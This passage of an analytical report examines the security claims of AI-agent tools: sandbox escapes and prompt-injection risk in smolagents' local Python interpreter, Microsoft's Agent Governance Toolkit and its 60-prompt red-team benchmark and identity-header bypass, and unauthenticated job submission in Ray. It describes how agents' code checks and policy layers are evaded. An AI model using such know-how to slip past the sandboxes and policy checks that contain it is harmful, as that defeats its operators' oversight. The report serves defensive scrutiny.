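The second half of the objection is stronger. The announcement used the word "safe" on the basis of a week's work on one library, and left out the finding that mattered most to people moving from pickle. Others have since repeated the conclusion without its limits. Kellas and colleagues write that safetensors "is considered a secure format after independent security audits", and in 2026 Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* quoted Hugging Face staff on the library's "security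 guarantees". The partners could have prevented much of this by adding a line to their list of findings saying that loading a safetensors file had passed the audit but converting a stranger's pickle file was still dangerous.

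## The smolagents Python interpreter

Safetensors is safer than pickle because a safetensors file cannot call functions. Hugging Face could not protect smolagents users the same way, because the library is designed to run code. smolagents is an open-source library for building agents, programs in which a language model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. In most such libraries, the model acts by naming a tool and its inputs in a fixed format. With a smolagents CodeAgent, the model writes a short Python program, and the library runs it without human review.

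### Why the code needs containment

A program can call several tools in a loop and combine their results. *Autonomous AI Agents* (Williams, 2025), an analysis for the security firm NCC Group, describes an agent that scanned a test machine and then wrote a loop to look up known vulnerabilities in 11 programs it had found. *smolagents 1.25.0* (Roucher, 2026), the README for that version, reports that agents that write programs take 30% fewer steps than agents that use the fixed format.

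The drawback is that the model can do anything Python can do unless something stops it. Williams pointed out that a scanned machine could send back text containing instructions for the agent. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the model will read. The maintainers list it as one of four dangers in the version 1.13.0 edition of Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, the library's security guide. The other three are that the model can make a mistake without any attacker involved, somebody can tamper with the model itself, and strangers can misuse an agent that is open to the public.

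### How LocalPythonExecutor works and what it shares

By default, the model's code runs on the developer's own machine through LocalPythonExecutor, an interpreter that the smolagents team wrote. It first turns the code into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the program's operations. The line "x = 2 + 3", for example, becomes an assignment that contains an addition. The interpreter then works through the tree one operation at a time. It has a separate function for each kind of operation it supports and stops with an error at any other kind.

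By default, the code can import only 11 standard modules, such as those for math and dates, but the developer can add others. A permitted module can give access to a forbidden one. For example, Python's module for random numbers holds a reference to the module that runs system commands, so the interpreter also checks what each operation returns. It stops a loop after a million iterations, and later versions stop any program after 30 seconds by default.

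The interpreter runs inside the application's own process, the same design that caused so much trouble for vm2. Code that gets past the checks can reach the application's files, network access, memory and passwords. A remote sandbox shares much less. When smolagents uses E2B, a commercial service that runs code on its own servers, it sends the code and receives the output without sending the developer's secrets.

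Even code that passes every check can do harm. In Hugging Face's example, the developer has permitted an image library, and the model's code uses it to fill the disk with 10,000 pictures. The interpreter doesn't intervene because its loop limit is 100 times higher and counts operations regardless of the resources each one uses. (As printed, the example has a typo that would make it overwrite a single file 10,000 times, but a correct version would work.)

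### From "designed for security" to "inherently risky"

An early edition of the guide, also titled Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, has no date. It mentions E2B but not Docker, a common tool for running programs in isolated containers. The release notes in Safety's *Smolagents*, a copy kept by a security company, show that the project added Docker in version 1.10.0, so the early text is probably older than that. By version 1.13.0 the maintainers had rewritten most of it:

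| Subject | Early guide | Guide for version 1.13.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the interpreter | "designed for security" | "a first layer of security" | Weaker claim |
| Running code locally | The default, with no general warning | "inherently risky" | Warning added |
| Known limits | "not watertight" | "certainly not watertight, as no local python sandbox can really be" | Stronger emphasis |
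| Past experience | No damage ever observed | The same | Kept |
| Sources of harm | A model trained to do harm | Also mistakes, prompt injection and public misuse | Three added |
| Remote sandbox | For the "extra cautious"; makes local harm "impossible" | The only secure way, though nothing is "100% safe" | Recommendation strengthened, guarantee deleted |

One phrase in the early guide describes an aim and the other a result, so they do not contradict each other. But a developer had to decide how much weight to give each, and the sentence about past experience encouraged trust. It was weak evidence, because the maintainers did not say that anyone had attacked the agents involved.

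Deleting "impossible" is the most valuable edit in the table, since no sandbox justifies that word. However, the maintainers left one error in place. They wrote in the 1.13.0 guide that targeted attacks of the kind they illustrated "require a supply chain attack", meaning that somebody has tampered with the model, but a few paragraphs earlier they had explained how a malicious web page could steer a model that nobody had tampered with.

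### Four reports from outside

The first escape to receive a CVE number was reported through huntr, a site that pays for reports of flaws in AI software. According to *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), an attacker could use permitted modules and functions to run any code on the host. The entry lists version 1.14.0 as vulnerable and 1.17.0 as fixed. For version 1.13.0, the maintainers had debated whether permission to import a package should cover everything inside it. They judged it safer to make developers approve each part, but chose the "much more practical" option of allowing everything except a blocklist of dangerous parts. That choice made this kind of flaw more likely, though NVD does not connect the two.

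huntr's *huggingface / smolagents* lists 23 reports, and only this one earned money. The reporter received $250, the site's rate for a high-severity flaw in the project, while stack.watch, a site that tracks vulnerabilities, lists the same flaw as critical with a score of 10 out of 10. An earlier report of sandbox escapes in version 1.13.0 ended as "informative", without payment or a CVE. Two later escape reports ended as duplicates. The list gives no reasons, so it is unclear why one escape was only information and another a vulnerability.

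Williams published the NCC Group analysis on 28 July 2025, a day after the CVE entry appeared. It concerns how developers configure the interpreter. Hugging Face's own course on agents, which had over 100,000 people signed up, included an example that permitted six extra packages without a warning. Three of them, all common data-handling tools, can read and write files. Williams gave an agent these permissions and prompted it to read source files and write a new one. It did so, though not every time. An attacker who controlled part of the prompt might have overwritten the agent's own code. The test script used ordinary commercial and open models, so the guide was wrong to say that such attacks require a compromised model.

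The next flaw involved Python's special attributes, whose names begin and end with two underscores. They expose the language's internals, and a program can follow them from a harmless object to a dangerous one. The maintainers had blocked access to them by default in version 1.11.0. *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape*, published by the security firm JFrog on 3 September 2025, showed that the check was incomplete and that prompt injection was enough to exploit it. The flaw became CVE-2025-9959, and version 1.21.0 fixed it. Hugging Face announced that "dunder calls are blocked!" ("dunder" is short for "double underscore"), but warned in the same post that the interpreter was still "not fully isolated".

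The fix was incomplete too. NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* places the remaining fault in three of the interpreter's functions, which handle function calls, "with" blocks and assignments that update a variable. Snyk's *smolagents@1.25.0* describes what is probably the same fault, present since version 1.21.0. Python calls some special methods automatically during ordinary operations, such as turning an object into text, so code can still trigger them when explicit calls are blocked.

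| Published | Report | Kind of fault | Fixed in | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2025 | CVE-2025-5120, through huntr | Permitted modules led to forbidden actions | 1.17.0 | Code fix |
| 28 July 2025 | NCC Group | Extra packages could read and write files | No code flaw reported | None mentioned by Williams |
| 3 September 2025 | CVE-2025-9959, from JFrog | Incomplete check on special attributes | 1.21.0 | Code fix and announcement |
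| 27 March 2026 | CVE-2026-4963, from VulDB | Incomplete fix of CVE-2025-9959 | None by 21 May 2026 | No reply, according to the advisory |

The last entry comes from VulDB, a vulnerability database that can assign CVE numbers. VulDB states that somebody told the vendor about the flaw early on and that the vendor "did not respond in any way". GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* has the same sentence in a second smolagents advisory from 2026, so it looks like a stock phrase. The entry gives no date for any message to Hugging Face and no address it was sent to. According to MITRE's record, VulDB reserved the CVE number and published the entry on the same day, less than nine hours apart. VulDB may have written to Hugging Face well before reserving the number, but the public record does not establish that the maintainers had a fair chance to answer.

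The maintainers had time to fix the flaw after it was published, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) still listed no solution on 21 May, almost eight weeks later. Snyk's *smolagents@1.26.0* also lists code injection through the interpreter in the next release.

### Contradictory statements in one release

The README for version 1.25.0, released on 14 May 2026, warns that the interpreter offers "best-effort mitigations only", "can be bypassed" and "must not be used as a security boundary", so developers should not use it to run untrusted code. But Hugging Face's reference page for the same version, *Python code executors*, stated that the restrictions on imports and built-in functions made the interpreter "suitable for running untrusted code".

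A programmer looking up the interpreter's settings would have opened the reference page and might never have seen the README's warning. In version 1.26.0, the maintainers removed the contradiction by deleting the claim of suitability from Hugging Face's *Python code executors* and writing, "It is not a security sandbox". They kept the description of the restrictions and added advice to run untrusted code in a remote executor.

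The new text is accurate, but it drops a claim that the project could probably defend. The interpreter is useful against the first danger in the 1.13.0 guide, which is an unintentional mistake by the model. If the model generates a system command by mistake, the interpreter returns an error, and the command was not an attempt to bypass the restriction. To tell developers what they gain from the interpreter, the maintainers could have written that it limits accidental damage but does not protect against anyone who can influence what the model reads.

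The recommended alternatives have also changed. JFrog had advised developers to switch to an executor based on WebAssembly, a format for running code in a restricted environment. The reference page for version 1.25.0 described that executor as offering strong "isolation guarantees", but the page for 1.26.0 doesn't mention it. The later README, Hugging Face's *smolagents*, no longer lists it. Developers who followed JFrog's advice would have to switch executors again when they upgraded.

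Remote executors have also had flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2025-14931* (2025) reports that smolagents unpacked pickle data in its remote executor without checking it, which could let an attacker run code. By version 1.25.0, pickle was off by default, and the reference page advised turning it on only for an execution environment the developer fully trusts. The advice makes sense if objects come back from the sandbox as pickles, because code inside the sandbox could then attack the machine outside it, which the early guide had said was impossible.

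Isolation also protects less when several agents work together. In the 1.13.0 guide, the maintainers explained that developers had to run such a system entirely inside the sandbox, and their examples pass a Hugging Face access token into the sandbox. Malicious code running there could not easily reach the developer's files, but it might steal the token.

### Which reports caused a rewording

Comparing dated versions shows whether a change came before or after a report, and a report cannot have caused a change that was already public. If the change came later, the best evidence that the report caused it is a link between the two, such as a citation of the report in the change. A close match in content is weaker evidence, and timing alone is weaker still.

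The guide was rewritten before any of the four reports. The copy of the release notes lists a change in version 1.13.0 by a contributor called aymeric-roucher, titled "Add detail on potential threats to system", which fits the new list of dangers. CVE-2025-5120 concerns the next version, and even the escape report that huntr closed as informative gives 1.13.0 as the version tested. The maintainers did know of some attacks, since the 1.13.0 guide links to further examples, so other outsiders may still have played a part. An undated Hugging Face post about the checks on returned values, introduced around versions 1.10.0 and 1.11.0, already warned that local execution is "NEVER 100% safe". On this evidence, the most substantial narrowing in the smolagents documentation was the maintainers' own work.

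The announcement of version 1.21.0 is the one most clearly connected to a report. JFrog's advisory links to the project's fix, and NVD lists the project's code change as a reference supplied by JFrog. The report very probably led to the fix, and therefore to the sentence announcing it. It did not lead to the same post's warning about isolation, because the team had already been writing the same thing for months.

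Timing is the only evidence that outside scrutiny influenced the README of version 1.25.0. The README appeared 48 days after CVE-2026-4963, and by then the public record supported its wording, "can be bypassed". But the README doesn't refer to any advisory, and the wording may be older than the release. The maintainers' long-standing doubts about local execution would explain it equally well.

Version 1.26.0, which corrected the reference page, also came after all the reports. The most likely immediate cause of the correction is the README, which already contained the phrase "not a security sandbox" and contradicted the page's old sentence. The reports may have contributed indirectly by prompting the README's warning. A commit message naming one of the CVEs would be much better evidence of their influence. The reports don't explain the removal of the WebAssembly executor, since none of the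 four described a flaw in it.

### Whether a CVE makes the interpreter a boundary

huntr, JFrog and VulDB supplied the three CVE entries, and Hugging Face supplied none of them. In the entry for CVE-2025-5120, huntr wrote that the flaw undermined "the core security boundary intended to isolate untrusted code". A maintainer could fairly object that the guide had already told developers to isolate such code elsewhere. If a security boundary depends on the project's agreement, an outsider cannot create one by assigning a number.

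Other statements by the project weaken this objection. Its reference page still described the interpreter as suitable for untrusted code in version 1.25.0, and the CVE Program's rules cover violations of implicit policies as well as explicit ones. The maintainers also fixed the first two escapes, much as the AngularJS team kept patching a sandbox that it said was not for security. All three CVE numbers were therefore reasonable when they were issued. A CVE number for a new escape from version 1.26.0 would be harder to justify, because the maintainers have removed the claim from both places.

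The second 2026 advisory, for version 1.24.0, which PyPI dates to 16 January, is much more doubtful. It describes how code in the interpreter can send requests to a company's internal systems. According to Snyk, the requests go through modules the developer has permitted. If so, the interpreter is doing what the developer allowed, as it was in Williams's test with the data packages, which did not lead to a CVE. Both cases are dangerous, but the remedy is to grant fewer permissions.

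CVE entries can also mislead users about what an update achieves. Someone who installed version 1.17.0 because of CVE-2025-5120 resolved that alert but still had the flaw that JFrog reported weeks later. Snyk's entries for the unfixed faults are less convenient but more informative, because no update will clear them and the developer has to consider a different executor.

If the maintainers think that escapes no longer qualify as vulnerabilities, they can ask for a "disputed" tag on CVE-2026-4963. They could also choose Docker as the executor in the README's first example, which would take one extra setting. In version 1.25.0, that example creates a CodeAgent with a web search tool and does not choose an executor. If the default is still the one in the 1.13.0 guide, anyone who copies the example runs code in the local interpreter after the model has read text from strangers' websites, despite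 the warning against this further down the page.

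## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checks each of an agent's proposed actions against written rules, whereas the smolagents interpreter is meant to contain the agent's code. Microsoft released the toolkit as open source on 2 April 2026 and claimed it was the first to address all ten risks on a widely used list for AI agents. That month, Microsoft also had a frank page on what the toolkit does not do. The page credits outsiders with three of its entries, but Microsoft kept its claim that the toolkit addresses all ten risks.

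### Checking an action before it runs

Many agents find their tools, such as programs that read files or send messages, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Microsoft's *Securing MCP* explains that a tool server sends a list of tools with descriptions, the model picks one and fills in the inputs, and the server carries out the request. The protocol does not check whether the agent is allowed to use that tool with those inputs.

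The toolkit adds that check between the model's choice and the tool. Suppose a developer writes a policy that lets an agent read files but not delete them. When the model asks to delete a file, the toolkit intercepts the request, compares it with the policy and denies it. For other requests, it can allow the action or wait for a person's approval. It logs each decision. If the check fails with an error, the toolkit blocks the action.

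The check is deterministic, so the same request under the same policy always gets the same result. If a malicious web page leads the model to request a deletion that the policy forbids, the check still blocks it. A prompt that tells the model never to delete files offers less assurance, because an attacker may get the model to ignore it.

The rule works only if every action passes through it. The policy engine normally runs as a library inside the agent's process. *AgentKernel* (2026), a paper that proposes a rival design, points out that a compromised agent, or any code that reaches the interpreter, can therefore change the rules, skip the check or call a tool directly. The danger is greatest for agents that write and run their own code, since an agent that can only name a tool and its inputs has no obvious way to alter the engine.

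The paper promotes a rival to the toolkit, but Microsoft agrees with its main point. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the toolkit as "application-layer middleware", not an operating-system kernel or hardware isolation. In its launch post, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, Microsoft had told readers to think of the policy engine as "the kernel for AI agents". According to Microsoft's release notes, version 3.6.0 in May added a container image that runs the checks beside the agent. That could remove the shared memory, as long as the agent has no other route to its tools.

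### Ten risks out of ten

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes rankings of common security problems, issued a ranking of ten risks for AI agents. They include goal hijacking, where an attacker redirects the agent, and memory poisoning, where an attacker plants false information for the agent to use later. Microsoft called its Agent Governance Toolkit "the first toolkit to address all 10 OWASP agentic AI risks" and matched each risk to a component.

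Other Microsoft documents cast doubt on several of the matches. The most detailed, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), is a self-assessment last updated in April. It uses a different OWASP list, which covers language-model applications in general, but examines many of the same components.

| Agentic risk | Component named at launch | What other Microsoft documents record |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | A classifier that judges intent | The toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning |
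| Supply chain | Signed plugins | Signing is optional, and the supply-chain scanner reports problems without blocking them |
| Code execution | "Execution rings", or levels of privilege | The rings were "previously stubs" (placeholder code) until version 3.6.0 |
| Rogue agents | Rings, falling trust scores and an automated kill switch | Only a person's command sets off the kill switch |

The self-assessment found that the toolkit fully mitigated none of the ten risks on its list, partly covered nine and left one out of scope. For six of them, the cause was that most integrations didn't connect the parts that could detect a problem to the part that blocks actions. For example, the prompt-injection detector worked as a separate tool, but no integration called it before an action. A counter of the agent's token use could warn that a budget had run out, but it never stopped anything.

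The assessment gives the toolkit's version as 1.1.0, but Microsoft had already reached 2.1.0 in March, so the project may have closed some gaps before launch. At least one remained, because the rings were stubs until May. Oddly, the assessment lists the rings among the toolkit's strongest protections.

In April Microsoft also scored the toolkit against a third OWASP list, for MCP, and reported seven risks fully covered and three partly covered. On another list it reported none fully covered, while the launch post claimed to "address" all ten risks on the agentic list. The lists contain different risks, so these results don't strictly contradict one another. Microsoft also used different standards of proof. It supported the launch claim by naming at least one relevant component per risk, but for the self-assessment it searched the code for each protection and tried to bypass it.

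In Microsoft's defence, "address" does not mean "eliminate", and the launch post warns that "no security layer is a silver bullet". Buyers comparing products may also want to know which component relates to which risk. But the post also claims that the toolkit addresses all ten risks "with deterministic, sub-millisecond policy enforcement". A classifier has to guess what text is meant to achieve, and the component for memory poisoning relies on a majority vote, which can be wrong. Microsoft could have written that the toolkit includes a component relevant to each of the ten risks and that some only give warnings.

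The speed claim was also slightly too broad. The launch post gave a latency below 0.1 milliseconds for 99% of checks. In a speed-test file dated March, Microsoft (2026) measured a 99th-percentile latency below that for simple rules, but 0.347 milliseconds for the full path of an allowed action, including logging. The limitations page adds that exchanges between agents on different machines typically take 5 to 50 milliseconds. These delays are all small for an agent that waits a second for its model to respond.

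### The 60-prompt benchmark

In its May 2026 README, Microsoft gave a second reason to trust the toolkit. It wrote that safety instructions in a prompt had "a 26.67% policy violation rate in red-team testing", compared with 0.00% for the toolkit.

Microsoft's *Benchmark* describes the test behind these numbers. The test has 60 prompts in four groups of 15. One group contains plainly destructive commands, another contains attempts to override the agent's instructions, and a third uses pretexts such as a false claim to be an administrator. The fourth contains legitimate requests, to check that the safeguard doesn't block useful work. Of the 45 adversarial prompts, 12 got past the prompt instructions and none got past the toolkit. Neither one blocked a legitimate request.

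The benchmark seems to have used a simulation instead of a real language model. According to its description, the baseline "simulates an LLM with a safety prompt" and catches about 80% of the direct commands and about 30% of the attempts to override instructions. The average response time of 0.02 milliseconds supports this reading, since Microsoft's speed-test file puts a call to a real model at 200 milliseconds or more.

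The 26.67% figure is therefore the failure rate of a program that Microsoft wrote to stand in for a model, and it depends on how Microsoft built that program. The benchmark lists a target of more than 5% violations for the baseline, so its designers expected the prompt instructions to do badly.

The stated catch rates don't fit the result very well either. If the simulation missed 20% of the 15 direct commands and 70% of the 15 override attempts, it would let through 13.5 prompts on average (3 + 10.5) from those two groups alone, more than the 12 reported for all three adversarial groups. The rates are approximate, so the mismatch doesn't prove an error, but a reader can't reconstruct the headline figure from them.

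In *Securing MCP*, Microsoft presented the number as the result of "relying on the model to follow rules" and didn't mention the simulation. It also wrote that the prompts covered the OWASP agentic risks, but the benchmark's description groups the prompts only by style of attack. Microsoft referred readers to the toolkit's benchmark file for the full method. A March copy of that file contains only speed tests, although Microsoft may have added a section on the red-team test later.

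Microsoft may well be right in its general conclusion that nobody should treat a prompt as a security boundary. The NCC Group test of smolagents and years of work on prompt injection support it better than this benchmark does.

### What zero failures in 45 tests can show

Suppose that the toolkit fails against a fraction p of all attacks and that the 45 prompts are a random sample of those attacks. The chance of seeing no failures is then (1 − p)⁴⁵. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

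p = 1 − 0.05^(1/45) ≈ 0.064

Zero failures in 45 tests are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6.4%, so the result supports a much weaker claim than "0.00%". Microsoft would need 299 prompts without a failure to bring that upper bound below 1%.

The evidence on legitimate requests is even weaker, because there were only 15. None were blocked, so the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 18% on the rate of blocking legitimate requests. Supporting Microsoft's stated target of fewer than 5% would take 59 legitimate requests with none blocked.

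Even these bounds are generous to the toolkit, because the prompts were not a random sample of attacks. Microsoft chose both the prompts and the rules. The rules limited database queries to reads and file access to one folder, and the adversarial prompts mostly asked for other things, such as deleting tables or running system commands. The benchmark's hypothesis was that the toolkit would block every prohibited action "defined in the Constraint Graph", which is nearly true by definition, because those are the actions its rules already prohibit. The test is worth running after every change because it can catch programming mistakes in the rules, but it can't reveal missing rules.

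Repeating a deterministic test doesn't help either. A rule that forbids deleting tables will block every attempt, and one that permits reading the customer table will allow every read, even when an attacker has persuaded the agent to copy the customer list. For any particular attack, the failure rate is either 0% or 100%. An overall rate depends on the mix of attacks, and a real attacker will choose one that works.

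The benchmark also tested a strict configuration that is not the default. The toolkit allows every action when no policy is loaded, so the same 45 prompts would presumably produce 45 violations.

A more informative experiment would give several real models the same tools and the same safety prompt, then count the harmful actions they complete with and without the toolkit. People who hadn't seen the rules would write the attacks, and some attacks would use only permitted steps. Models with the toolkit would probably still complete far fewer harmful actions than models with the prompt alone, but the count would be unlikely to stay at zero.

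### The limitations page

Microsoft's limitations page opens with "Transparency is a feature", and most of the page is transparent. According to the first entry, the toolkit governs what agents do, not what they think or say. If a policy lets an agent read a database and post messages, the agent can post the customer list to a public channel. Each action is allowed on its own, and the toolkit doesn't detect that together they leak data.

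According to the second entry, the audit log records what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but does not verify that the action succeeded. In *Securing MCP*, Microsoft wrote that the log records every attempt, decision and "execution outcome", and then linked to the limitations page. A company that relied on the description in *Securing MCP* could reach the wrong conclusion when investigating an incident.

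The entry with the most immediate consequences is that the toolkit, by default, allows every action if a developer forgets to load a policy. The dashboard still shows the status "governed". This conflicts with the launch post, where Microsoft listed "Make security the default, not an add-on" among the lessons it had learned. Developers can switch to a strict mode that denies everything a rule does not permit, and a separate command checks whether any policy is in force. Microsoft says it is building a warning for anyone who starts the toolkit without a policy.

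Allowing everything by default lets a developer add the toolkit to a working agent without breaking it. The PyTorch developers accepted that some programs would break when they made their restricted loader the default, but the affected users got an error message. A developer who forgets to load a policy in the toolkit sees a reassuring dashboard instead.

Three of the entries name an outside source:

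| Credited source | What the toolkit does not control | Microsoft's example |
|---|---|---|
| Mojar AI | The documents an agent reads | An agent summarises a confidential personnel document in a chat message, and the policy permits both steps |
| Moltbook | Passwords and access tokens that an agent keeps between tasks | An agent still holds an email token from an earlier task when an attacker takes control of it |
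| Periculo | Incorrect set-up | A developer forgets to load the policy files, and the toolkit enforces nothing |

Microsoft named the critic beside each limitation, which makes the cause of these changes unusually clear. It gave little detail about how the critics worked, describing Periculo's work as red-team analysis and that of the other two only as "external analysis". Moltbook is also the name of a social network for AI agents, so it is unclear from the credit whether a company, a person or an agent noticed the problem.

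The limitations page is also incomplete. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment for companies considering the software, reports that an independent red team published 15 specific ways to bypass the toolkit, though it judged the architecture sound on paper. The limitations page has no such list of bypasses.

Microsoft did implement some of its plans. The limitations page says the team was working on a way for agents to declare their intended actions so that the toolkit could check them first. Version 3.5.0, released on 8 May, added such a process. The self-assessment had warned that the toolkit's log could leak passwords because it stored the full inputs of every tool call. The June release expanded the range of credentials the toolkit removes from its records.

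### Agent identity taken from the caller

The launch post offered cryptographic identities and trust scores as the defense against identity abuse, where one agent acts under another's name. flyingpenguin's *Authentication Bypass in Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit at 573f989*, a post on a security blog, examined one snapshot of the code and found that the toolkit never checked who was calling.

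In the toolkit's version for the Go programming language, the sender of a web request wrote the agent's name in a header, and the toolkit accepted it without checking. It logged the action under that name, counted the call toward that agent's limit, and evaluated the request against its policies as if that agent had sent it. If a policy gave a finance agent more permissions than a chat agent, a caller could presumably gain them by using the finance agent's name.

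The versions for Rust, Python and .NET also accepted the name from whoever made the request. The TypeScript version took it from the developer's configuration and left any checking to the surrounding application. None of the five versions tied the name to a verified identity before using it. In the .NET version, if the developer had not set up authentication, all requests without a name also got the same anonymous identity, without a warning.

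Microsoft had written functions to verify identities, but only their tests called them, and the components that handled requests had no setting that let a developer add a verification function. Even if called, the main Rust function would not have verified the other agent's identity. It was described in a code comment as asking the other agent to sign a random message, but it signed the message itself with a key it already held, then checked its own signature. The .NET and TypeScript versions did much the same, and the Go version only checked that a key had the right length.

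flyingpenguin based these findings on the source code, which is good evidence here because anyone can repeat the search for calls to a function. The post goes a little far when it predicts that every deployment built according to the documentation will have the flaw, since a company may already authenticate its agents before their requests reach the toolkit. A library can reasonably leave that job to the application around it. But Microsoft had advertised verified identity as part of the product, so it could not also treat verification as someone else's responsibility.

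The finding also shows why a large number of tests is weak evidence of safety. At launch, Microsoft advertised more than 9,500 tests, some of which presumably covered the identity functions. Those tests could all pass while the running toolkit accepted any name it received.

Microsoft's later changes closely match the criticism. By the time version 3.6.0 came out in May, the Go documentation described a new arrangement that refuses requests unless the developer supplies a way to establish the caller's identity. The old behaviour remains available under a name that begins with "LegacyTrustedHeader", to give existing users time to switch. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification dated 17 May, sets rules that all five language versions must follow. Version 4.0.0, released on 1 June, required agents to prove they hold their keys when they use the central registry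 and stopped the toolkit from automatically trusting unknown identities. Eight days later, version 4.1.0 added signature checks when agents register.

It is unclear whether flyingpenguin prompted any of this, because the post is undated and the release notes do not mention it. The identity entry on the limitations page covers only a difference in how the five versions format names, but that page was evidently written before version 4.0.0. The release notes also don't give a CVE number for the identity fixes, so a company that relies on automated vulnerability alerts might not learn that its older logs could contain false names.

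### Broad claims beside the limitations

Microsoft kept its broad claims when it published the narrower ones. When it edited the launch post on 6 May, it left in the sentence about being first to address all ten risks. The May README says the toolkit covers all ten "with 13,000+ tests". It also has a short paragraph headed "What it doesn't do", but that paragraph explains only that the toolkit doesn't moderate model output. It doesn't mention that the toolkit allows everything until someone loads a policy, or that permitted actions can combine into an attack.

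Similarly, the release notes tell users to run a command to "confirm" compliance with the OWASP list, but the limitations page says that the toolkit is not a "turnkey compliance solution". A command can confirm that certain components are present, but it is harder to tell whether they would stop an attack in a particular company's system. The self-assessment tells organisations to get their own assessment from qualified auditors.

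*Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), an outside summary of the project from 28 May, makes an even stronger claim, saying the toolkit makes it "structurally impossible for an agent to violate policy". The summary doesn't put this phrase in quotation marks, so the wording may be the summariser's own, but readers could plausibly take the same claim from the project's description of itself. The claim is false for any agent that can run code in the same process as the policy engine, and for any action that never passes through the toolkit.

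Microsoft could defend a narrower version: "With a deny-by-default policy loaded, the toolkit blocks every tool call that the policy does not permit, provided that the call passes through the toolkit and the agent cannot alter the toolkit." This version includes the conditions, and an outsider could refute it by showing that a single forbidden call got through under them.

Other people repeated the broad version of the claim. A guide for developers, also titled *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, says the project covers all ten risks and cites the 13,000 tests. PolicyLayer's *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts* calls the 60-prompt test "the cleanest benchmark in agent security this month" and says the result "should end the argument" about whether fixed rules are worth their drawbacks. The test used a simulated model, so it can't settle that question.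 Rubinlake was more careful, describing the toolkit as the first "to claim coverage" of all ten risks and summarising its main limitations.

### The OpenSSF application

Microsoft wrote in the launch post that it hoped to move the toolkit to a foundation, where a wider community could govern it. Because the project now wanted something from outside reviewers, they had some influence over the toolkit's wording. The organisations it approached included the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation that supports security projects.

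A reviewer called the OpenSSF application "a bit misleading". The author then narrowed it, without changing any code, by removing the description "production-grade", deleting the headline number of tests and correcting the list of maintainers.

The deletions were sensible. The toolkit was still in public preview, and changes to it might break users' programs, so calling it "production-grade" overstated its stability. The number of tests reflected effort more than protection, as the unused identity functions show.

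The list of maintainers also matters to a foundation because a project that depends on one person may not survive that person's departure. Rubinlake found that contributions to the toolkit were heavily concentrated in one maintainer and that 265 issues were open. The corrected list later grew again. That may be entirely proper, since projects recruit people and a foundation would normally welcome it. To judge the longer list, a reviewer would have to check whether the people on it review and accept changes.

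The corrections changed only the application, not the toolkit's other pages. The May README still displayed the test count. In the notes for versions 3.6.0 and 3.7.0, also from May, Microsoft called the packages "production-quality" in the same sentence that warned of breaking changes. Microsoft opened the June notes for version 4.0.0 by inviting users to "Ship agents to production without losing sleep". A reviewer can insist on accurate wording in a document that the foundation has to approve, but has much less say over a company's publicity.

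The application to another foundation made equally broad claims. On 20 April, imran-siddique (2026) asked LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's group for AI projects, to accept the toolkit. The application, *Proposal*, promised "execution sandboxing" and "zero-trust identity", meaning that the system verifies every agent and trusts none by default. The privilege rings, which the launch post had presented as the protection against unsafe code, remained stubs for several more weeks.

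The OpenSSF review prompted at least one other project to audit its own figures in the same way. A private email would have led to corrections in only one document. An advantage of reviewing applications in public is that people from other projects can read the exchange and ask the same questions about their own figures.

Public threads also let in bad advice, and in this one an AI account gave false guidance. An applicant who followed it could have wasted time or made the application less accurate. The applicant might reasonably have assumed that someone answering in the thread spoke for the foundation. Applicants can check against OpenSSF's page on its technical council, which lists the members, an official mailing list and email address, and a link to the process that projects have to follow. On the same page, OpenSSF invites any community member to take part in discussions, so a comment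 in a thread carries no authority by itself.

Microsoft had built a partial defence against suspicious accounts into the toolkit's own repository. Version 3.3.0, released in April, included a check that examines people who open issues or propose changes for signs of coordinated fake activity, such as posting across many projects at once. The check marked established contributors as high risk, and the next release corrected it. Even a perfect version would assess only an account's behaviour, so it could not detect wrong advice, which was the problem in the OpenSSF thread.

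In June 2026, the toolkit was not on OpenSSF's list of approved initiatives and projects. The list does not show whether the foundation had rejected the application, the author had withdrawn it or the review was still going on. Microsoft's (2026) index of its proposals listed seven to outside organisations as open on 20 April, including one to collaborate with OpenSSF's working group on AI security. The LF AI & Data application was still open in mid-May. The toolkit is also not among the ten projects listed on the website of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which also hosts agent software.

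Rubinlake advises companies to try the toolkit on one unimportant agent, and not to depend on it until its packages are stable and it has moved to a foundation.

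## Ray and the defence that the behaviour is intended

Microsoft made broad claims for its Agent Governance Toolkit and put the limits on a separate page. Anyscale promised much less for Ray, the open-source framework it developed for running AI workloads across many machines. It told users to run Ray only on a trusted network, because Ray itself did not control who could use it. In 2023 researchers reported that anyone who could connect to a Ray system could run code on it. Anyscale replied that Ray was meant to run code. By March 2024, attackers had taken over hundreds of Ray systems exposed to the internet.

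### How a job reaches the cluster

A Ray cluster is a group of machines that share work. A developer sends a job (a command to run) as a web request to the cluster's dashboard, and Ray runs it with whatever access the cluster has. By default, Ray did not check who had sent the request, so a stranger who could reach the dashboard had the same powers as the owner without having to find a bug first.

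A login page on the dashboard would have solved only part of the problem. According to Ray's security page, a separate service lets developers work with a cluster interactively, and Ray also passes Python objects in a form of pickle, the format that can hide commands in PyTorch checkpoints. Authentication, which checks who is connecting, would have to cover all of these routes.

In an undated forum thread, *Securing the Ray clusters*, one user described Ray as "essentially wide open" to anyone who knew where a cluster was. The reply was that securing clusters was up to users, that no authentication seemed to be planned, and that the project could use more documentation on the topic.

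### Anyscale's reply in 2023

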